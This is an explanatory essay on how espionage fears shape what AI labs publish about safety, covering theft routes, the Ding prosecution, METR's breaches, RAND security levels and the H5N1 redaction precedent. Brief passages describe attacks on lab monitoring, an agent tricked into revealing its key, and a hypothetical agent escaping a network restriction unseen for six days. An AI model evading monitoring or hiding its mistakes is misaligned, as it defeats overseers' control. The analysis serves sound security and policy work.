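# How fear of espionage changes what AI labs publish about safety

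## What do AI labs hold that a foreign state would want?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They also do two kinds of safety work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Tests, risk reports and incident reports describe how dangerous a particular model is. The labs publish only some of this work. They have commercial, legal and reputational reasons to withhold the rest, and espionage is another reason, because a foreign government can read anything a lab publishes. American companies and officials usually have China's government in mind. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published and shared its work because of concerns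 about how China would use it.

How strong a reason the risk of espionage gives a lab to publish less about safety depends on what the lab has that is worth taking, and on how many ways a foreign intelligence service could get it besides reading the lab's papers.

### The secrets

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them and has enough chips can run the model at once, or retrain it for other purposes, without doing any of the research that produced it.

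Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives examples such as new model designs, methods for cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

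Stolen weights give a rival one model, but a stolen insight can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a lab trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the method before its inventors described it in public could have made all its later models more usable and better aligned, even without stealing a finished model. Because the technique is both safety work and a trade secret, it complicates any attempt to separate the two.

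Labs also guard their training data and their infrastructure, meaning the chips, the networks that join them and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single machine. Safety work adds a kind of secret that RAND's inventory leaves out, which is what a lab knows about the faults in its own models and safeguards. A list of requests that get past a model's refusals, or of actions that the lab's monitoring misses, would be useful to a hostile service even if it didn't help that service build AI. Tests at two labs have already produced findings of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports in *Updates*, its running list of posts, that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, another METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research did the same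 at OpenAI and also found some.

### The ways out

Weights fill very large files, so a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for big transfers. Insights can't be guarded this way because they sit in code, slides, chat logs and people's heads, and some fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's study said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

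They list 44 methods of attack, drawing on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half in San Francisco and half remote. Many of the methods are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting stolen passwords, outdated software or a database left open by mistake. The experts judged that an amateur could carry out several of these, because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

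Other methods work through people. An employee can copy files, and a former employee can take a training method to a new job without recognising it as a secret. Intelligence services can bribe, blackmail or seduce staff, or train their own candidates for years before they apply for a job. They can also send someone to a conference to ask friendly technical questions, which spies call elicitation. AI researchers are easy targets for this because their profession encourages open discussion. The workshop participants ranked espionage through people above every other threat. Their ranking is the judgement of a small group, not a count of actual thefts, but it fits the fact that employees can carry some of a lab's secrets in their heads.

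A lab also exposes information through its public service, because every answer from a model reveals a little about its weights. Researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, but experts disagree widely about how much could be extracted this way. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, also requires no break-in.

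A foreign state can also learn about a lab's research by reading. Outsiders can partly infer a model's design from published test results and the speed of its replies. Drafts of papers, conference talks and grant applications may describe an insight outright. A lab that decides not to publish closes this channel, which is one of dozens.

### What the labs publish about safety, and who reads it

AI labs first published research papers and later added more regular documents. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) said developers of advanced AI should publish a summary of their tests for each main category of risk, a safety framework explaining how they evaluate those risks, a system card (a description of a model and its test results) whenever they release a model or add a major capability, and a risk report at least every six months.

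A risk report is a lab's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and describes the monitoring and security measures that support this argument. Incident reports cover what has gone wrong, including the lab's own failures and misuse by its customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, describes people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to estimate how much more harm they did with AI than they could have done without it.

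METR is among the most regular users of these documents. It published separate reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and in September its president gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists read the reports for news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) used the August report to tell the public that Anthropic had a stronger model it did not plan to release. Security specialists also read them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's admission that for eleven months it overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

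Foreign intelligence officers can read the same pages. From the August report, they would learn about the unreleased model and the overlooked gap, and that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities. They would then know that there is something new to look for, though not how to build a model.

### What courts have established

The fullest public record of a theft of American AI secrets comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network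 card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. This was all infrastructure, in the terms used above, and the department's account mentions neither model weights nor safety work.

While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own company in China. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

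A San Francisco jury found former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the prosecution had not produced enough evidence of this.

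Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria saw no evidence at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone there the secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

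On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a sentence of up to ten years.

In October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's company and an investment firm called MiraclePlus, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The statute the department used covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, so it did not need to show that Ding had worked for Beijing. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

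The case proves that one insider could take a large body of AI secrets over the course of a year, but not that a state was behind him. It also provides little evidence of what China's intelligence services do elsewhere, because a competent operation would look very different from Ding's and would be far less likely to end in court.

### Attacks on an outside evaluator

Labs also share secrets deliberately when they let outsiders test their models. In an account of its own security, METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into four classes. The least sensitive is material it has already published, followed by unpublished results from public models. The third class covers outputs from private models, including hidden chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), and the keys that give access to those models. The most sensitive class covers model designs, training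 processes, release dates and internal incidents, so METR guards information about a lab's incidents as closely as information about its training methods.

Attackers reached METR twice in the spring of 2026. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login. A flaw in the application, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently disabled the login and left the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the open system, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits on public models. METR did not notice the extra traffic because it was used to running huge evaluations.

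The May campaign was more serious. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers use AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and try to trick staff into giving up their credentials. In the same period, METR had accidentally left a route from its public transcript viewer into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had interacted with the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

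METR does not attribute either incident to a state. The May attackers appeared to want money, and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR is a careful organisation, but everyday mistakes brought it close to exposing labs' secrets only months after it published *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A lab that hesitates to show its work to outside reviewers can cite this. METR showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

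### Warnings without public proof

Stronger claims about state espionage rest on testimony that outsiders can't check. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, spoke to insiders at the leading labs for an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times in June 2024 that they had found minimal security, with staff taking laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work on AI. One insider told them about a conversation in which a lab's security official dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The Harrises were rightly baffled by this, because a spy service has no reason to reveal what it has taken.

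Edouard Harris went further and said that American labs' work "is just being stolen on a routine basis", but he named no specific theft. The brothers also declined to link particular problems to particular labs, to protect their sources, and the State Department said that their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Their first-hand account covers poor security habits in 2024, which make theft plausible but do not show that it happened.

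Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts the course of AI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the labs had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. He said they thought China could take whatever it really wanted, and that their job was to make that difficult and annoying. The people he was quoting are well placed to know, but they are anonymous and the remark is second-hand. The word "probably" also suggests a working assumption more than a discovery, and a security officer could sensibly assume this even if no spy had ever got in.

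### How secure are the labs?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five levels usually used to rate a lab's security. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Size of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
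| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | A hundred specialists for a year, up to $10 million |
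| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND promises less for level 5, the highest, saying only that one could plausibly claim such a system would stop most operations at that level. Even level 4 is demanding, because the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations at that level every year.

The labs' current security levels are hard to establish. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met level 3, which would mean that none could reliably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that the labs' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave a personal estimate instead. Labs do publish descriptions of their controls. Anthropic's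 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 risk report both have a section on the security of model weights.

By July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the two lowest security levels and could probably begin on level 3. This is a cautious guess about practice, and it does not address states. Specialists are still defining what the top level would require. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt, appeared in 2026. Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not get the labs to that level.

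A lab can also protect its weights much better than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, consider it reasonable for a lab to aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. To defend its ideas against a state at level 4, a lab would ban wireless internet from its secure buildings, restrict foreign travel and require staff to report their relationships. At level 5 it might house staff on site. The experts RAND consulted did not generally dispute that strong security is necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost in a particular organisation.

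RAND's scheme also introduces review of staff publications at level 4, and the levels are cumulative, so a lab is supposed to have already addressed the risks from its insiders, laptops and suppliers. A lab that withholds safety work without taking those steps still keeps it from rival companies, university researchers and governments with weak intelligence services. But China's intelligence services are among the best equipped to get it by other means, and they may already have it if Kokotajlo's informants are right.

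## How could publishing a safety result help a rival state?

How much a rival state gains from a lab's safety work depends on the document. Some safety papers would help it build better models. Others would help it attack or misuse existing models, and a few contain knowledge about weapons that has little to do with AI.

### Safety methods that also make models better

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A lab trains a "reward model" to predict people's judgements of a model's answers, then trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF because they wanted models to do what people intend, but it also made the models much better products.

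OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared models trained this way with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the researchers applied RLHF to a model as large as GPT-3, people preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. One early reader, in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, overstated the result as equal performance from a model about a hundred times smaller. People can prefer a model's answers even if it has less knowledge. Still, any rival that read the paper learned how to make a small, cheap model far more useful.

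Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this kind of by-product a capability externality. They imagine a researcher trying to raise a model's score on a safety test. The researcher has clearly made the model safer if the score rises while the model's general ability stays the same. But if the score rises only because the model has become more intelligent, the effect on safety is unclear, since a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage. Truthfulness, for example, can improve because a model knows more facts, which is ordinary capability, or because it is more honest about what it doesn't know.

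Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general capability, and to report the two together. They do this for anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it has seen before, and show that some methods improve it without making the model much better at its ordinary task. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on some safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A method that does well on such a benchmark may interest a rival mainly as a way to build stronger models. But a rival that builds stronger models by other means will probably get the same safety improvement without reading the paper.

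Nobody knows how much RLHF sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, debated this with a critic in the comments on the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

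A state whose labs are behind could gain more from a single safety paper than rough guesses about the whole field would imply, because it can skip the experiments that led to the result.

### Methods, targets and weak points

A safety paper has to describe its method, or nobody can check the result. For a training technique, this means describing how the lab trains its models. OpenAI's RLHF paper, for example, gave the sizes of its models and compared versions trained with and without some of the original training data mixed back in. Rivals could copy the better choice instead of finding it by trial and error. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a safety paper about reward models, warns in its assessment of its own risks that reward models may reduce the expertise needed to train AI systems, and so increase the number of people who could train them for harmful purposes.

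A published result can also help a rival by showing that something is possible, even if the rival learns nothing about the method. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 led others to build similar models sooner, partly because of the publicity. A safety evaluation can have the same effect. If a lab reports that its model can find and exploit software flaws without help, other developers learn that this can be done and is worth paying for.

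The evaluation itself may also be useful to a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Testers also develop techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, since a weak attempt to draw out an ability could miss a danger. These techniques often work as well outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

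Reports on safeguards can help even a state that has no plans to build AI. If a report reveals an unfixed gap in a lab's filters, a hostile intelligence service can use the lab's own model for hacking or propaganda. This information loses much of its value once the lab fixes the gap, while a good training method remains useful for years.

Finally, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to contain questions about biological weapons, and usually the answers. Specialists write these tests, so whoever gets one also gets some of their knowledge. A state with its own weapons laboratories probably knows most of it already. It is less likely to know the weak points of another country's computer networks. Researchers may need to study those weak points in detail to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do. Bucknall and colleagues use this example to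 show how AI safety research can expose secrets unrelated to AI.

### Which safety research could rivals do together?

Rivals have shared safety technology before, including American devices against unauthorised nuclear detonation, and Bucknall and colleagues ask where they could do the same with AI. They consider four risks:

- The work might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
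- It might help the rival more than the country that shares it, and so narrow the leader's advantage.
- It might expose other sensitive information, such as knowledge about weapons or infrastructure.
- It might give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

Publishing carries most of these risks as well, although nobody can plant a backdoor in a lab's software by reading its papers.

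The study applies the four risks to four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are agreed rules and good practices, including safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

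| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

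Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification usually confirms something one side has already declared, so neither side needs to learn how to build a better model. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining risks are practical. Engineers may need to know a lot about a chip to design a check that runs on it, and inspectors in a data centre may notice its security systems while counting its processors.

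Protocols are safer still, because they mostly record common knowledge. Infrastructure is a harder case, because a computer cluster built for safety research can also train a harmful model. Evaluations can reveal both weapons knowledge and techniques for improving a model's performance, but the risk varies widely among them. A test of whether a model makes biased statements reveals no military secrets, and neither does general software for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, as long as the dangerous questions are kept out of it.

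These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh them against the benefits of working together. Protocols also get low ratings partly because they contain little that is new, which limits what anyone can gain from sharing them. The table leaves out new training methods and studies of how models work inside, which are the alignment research a rival lab would probably read most eagerly. The study mentions RLHF as a safety technique that also improves capabilities, but it doesn't rate training methods as an area.

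### When publication helps attackers more

Other people can use a published result to protect themselves, so a lab also has to consider what they would lose if it kept the result secret. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare that loss with the help publication gives attackers. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps them most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on whether publication brings more people to work on the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how quickly the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

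Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers may find the flaw on their own, and once the maker knows about it, programmers can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Computer security researchers therefore usually warn the maker privately and publish later. A dangerous pathogen is harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Nuclear weapons are harder still to defend against, because they have no equivalent of a patch.

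AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about openness from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that those ideas may not fit AI. Some AI misuse exploits people or institutions instead of code. If someone publishes a better way to produce convincing fake messages, a software update can't make people harder to fool. Even when the fault is in a model, developers may not know how to remove it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler test in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. He would consider withholding a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

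These tests give mixed results for China. Its researchers can certainly use what American labs publish. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers than any other country since 2017. But researchers this strong would also discover many of the same things themselves, so a paper would mostly save them time. Even a few months may matter a great deal to a lab that thinks it is in a race.

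A safety result that helps a rival can also protect the country that published it. If a Chinese lab copies an American method and its models become less likely to deceive people, the lab has caught up in one respect, but Americans are safer too.

Wasil and colleagues add that a lab can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This is a good reason to pause before publishing, but a weaker reason for withholding it indefinitely. While the result is withheld, outside researchers who might have found a flaw in the lab's work can't examine it.

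### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already tried to publish a finding while withholding the dangerous part. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

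Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, to review both. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The journals could report that H5N1 was able to adapt to mammals, but the board wanted them to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It could not legally require this. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* notes that the board also did not want to keep those details from people with a legitimate need for them.

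The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further corrections.

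NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported Fouchier's clarification that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus from each other. The majority had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature. It also worried that other countries would share less with the United States if it censored information they might need in a pandemic.

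The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data could enable misuse right away and that the altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently outside the laboratory and health officials had no way to spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Redaction also posed a more practical problem. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them and no agency wanted to run one. His explanation fits the board's report, in which both the majority and the dissenters called for such a system.

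Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated publication as an export. It granted him a licence in April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's paper reported that as few as five mutations could let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The board had asked him to make some scientific clarifications and to add nothing that would help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne.

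The board also concluded that it had stepped in too late, because the work was finished and the manuscripts were ready for print. US policies since then have put the main review before the research begins. Epstein notes that these policies cover only government-funded research, so even a close copy of them would not cover AI research that private labs fund themselves.

An AI lab that wants to publish a redacted safety paper has the same difficulty deciding who should get the redacted details. Its advantage over the flu researchers is that it can often give trusted outsiders access to the model itself. But it may also face more capable readers. The board was thinking mainly of people who would need step-by-step details, while a foreign state with good AI researchers could fill in many of the gaps.

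### Four invented documents

Suppose a lab finds a pattern of activity that appears inside its model when the model lies, and writes a paper explaining how to look for such patterns. A rival lab could use the method to check its own models, and perhaps to control what they say. If the paper reports results from the lab's newest model, the rival might also learn about that model's design. The lab can avoid most of that risk by repeating the experiment on a model whose weights are already public.

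Defenders would gain a great deal from publication, because outside researchers could test whether the pattern tracks lying or something that often accompanies it, such as uncertainty. Publication may also carry a subtler risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on understanding models from the inside, warns that work like this may make people worry less about deceptive AI, and that companies or countries may then race harder. But any convincing safety result could have that effect, so it is a weak reason to withhold this one.

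A training method against deception is a harder case. A lab might reward its model for reporting its own mistakes and use a second model to catch the ones it hides. The trained model would deceive users less often, and it would also complete more long programming tasks because it would no longer build on errors it had concealed. A rival that copied the method would get a model that is better at programming as well as more honest, and the paper's method section would save it months of work on the rewards. Publication would also let every other lab adopt the method, and independent researchers could test whether the model has become honest or has only learned to hide its mistakes better.

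Before deciding whether to publish, the lab should measure the method's effects on deception and programming ability separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. If the programming gains are small, the rival gets little except more honest models, which the lab has no good reason to fear. If the gains are large, the lab could publish the evidence that the method reduces deception and first share the full details with only a few outside teams. Those teams could check the result, but other labs would have to wait for the method.

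The bioweapons test suite is the easiest of the four to withhold. It might contain several hundred questions that specialists wrote about growing and handling dangerous viruses, with model answers and the prompts that drew the best performance from each model. A state with an advanced weapons programme would learn little biology from it, though the prompts might help it get better performance from its own models. A small group of terrorists could learn much more from the answers. Other labs and government testers need the questions, but the public doesn't, and publishing them could ruin the test because future models might be trained on them and score well without having the underlying ability. The lab can still publish the scores, the range of skills it tested and how it chose the pass mark, so outsiders can argue about whether the test was strict enough.

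In the last example, an AI agent working inside a lab gets around a network restriction, and the monitoring system misses it for six days. The lab's incident report explains what the agent was doing, how it got out and why nobody noticed. A rival state learns almost nothing from the report about training a model, but if the hole is still open, the state's hackers learn how to move through the lab's network without setting off an alarm. Other labs learn to look for the same hole in their own systems, and regulators learn that the lab's monitoring failed.

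The lab can reduce the danger by fixing the vulnerability before publishing and privately warning other labs that are likely to have the same one. After that, the main details left to protect are those about the agent's work, such as an unreleased product, and the lab can remove them without hiding the failure.

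## Do labs hold back safety techniques, and is espionage the reason?

People who have worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic say that all three withhold some safety research. The labs also publish many safety papers, and their yearly counts have not collapsed. Staff mostly attribute the withholding to competition, reputation and the effort of writing up results. In 2023 DeepMind told members of Congress that concern about China was making it rethink what it published, which is the clearest sign that foreign states also matter.

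### What people inside the labs say

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from all three labs. Its author, who was then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, searched for the labs' publication policies and asked current and former employees about them. The author is confident that frontier labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and calls parts of the essay speculative. The author warns that the accounts are not thorough or balanced, and thinks ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of the unpublished work.

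The most specific account comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers now had to convince several colleagues before publishing. According to one essay's summary, former researchers said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

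The embargo applied to generative AI in general, so the report does not establish how many safety papers it delayed. But safety work may have suffered too. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a statistical comparison of the labs' output, reports that DeepMind safety researchers known to its author said resources and permission to publish had become harder to get.

Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the lab publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because they were describing different kinds of work. Gao later added that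 other people at OpenAI might find it harder to ignore pushback. Steven Adler, who has left the company, met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk.

*On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered more freedom on the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people until OpenAI disbanded it.

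By these accounts, Anthropic is the most willing of the three labs to publish safety research. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the same author that its policy was to publish such research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits against the commercial cost and the danger of helping others build more powerful models, and leaned towards publication. More recently a lead researcher there said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a result was against the work of writing it up. Both people had some reason to describe their employer kindly, whereas much of the criticism of the other two labs comes from people who had already left them.

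### How much safety research still comes out

The most useful count of safety research by lab and year comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety. The count includes research that could help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as studies of how models work inside, methods of overseeing them and tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes system cards and research on making models more capable.

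| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If the labs kept up the pace of those five months, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers in 2026, DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12. That would be DeepMind's highest figure in the table, after two years of decline. The dip in 2025 fits a six-month embargo, which delays papers without cancelling them. It could also be chance, since the numbers are small enough for two or three papers to make a visible difference. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and the Future of Life Institute continued it, so a slight change in what they counted could also have changed the totals.

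The bigger weakness is that nobody outside the labs knows how much safety research they do. A lab could still publish twenty papers a year after tripling its internal safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which found 80 papers from the same three labs between January 2022 and July 2024, has the same limitation and acknowledges it. Labs might withhold results to avoid helping competitors, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

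Other counts suggest that safety work is easier to publish than capabilities work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed a fifth of corporate papers on generative AI (255 of 1,272) as work on safety and reliability, compared with a seventh of academic papers. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025. DeepMind's total output on generative AI fell more between 2020 and 2024 than that of any other institution in the comparison, except possibly Meta, so it was already publishing less before the Financial Times reported the embargo.

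A high share of safety papers can be misleading because the share rises when a lab stops publishing other research. This is the main problem with *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, which used an AI model to classify 378 blog posts and papers on the three labs' websites by title. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that the analysis had skipped Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety results appear. Another objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, so safety's share of published work is a poor guide to its share of all their research. That commenter thought many labs were still good about publishing safety work, even when it was commercially useful.

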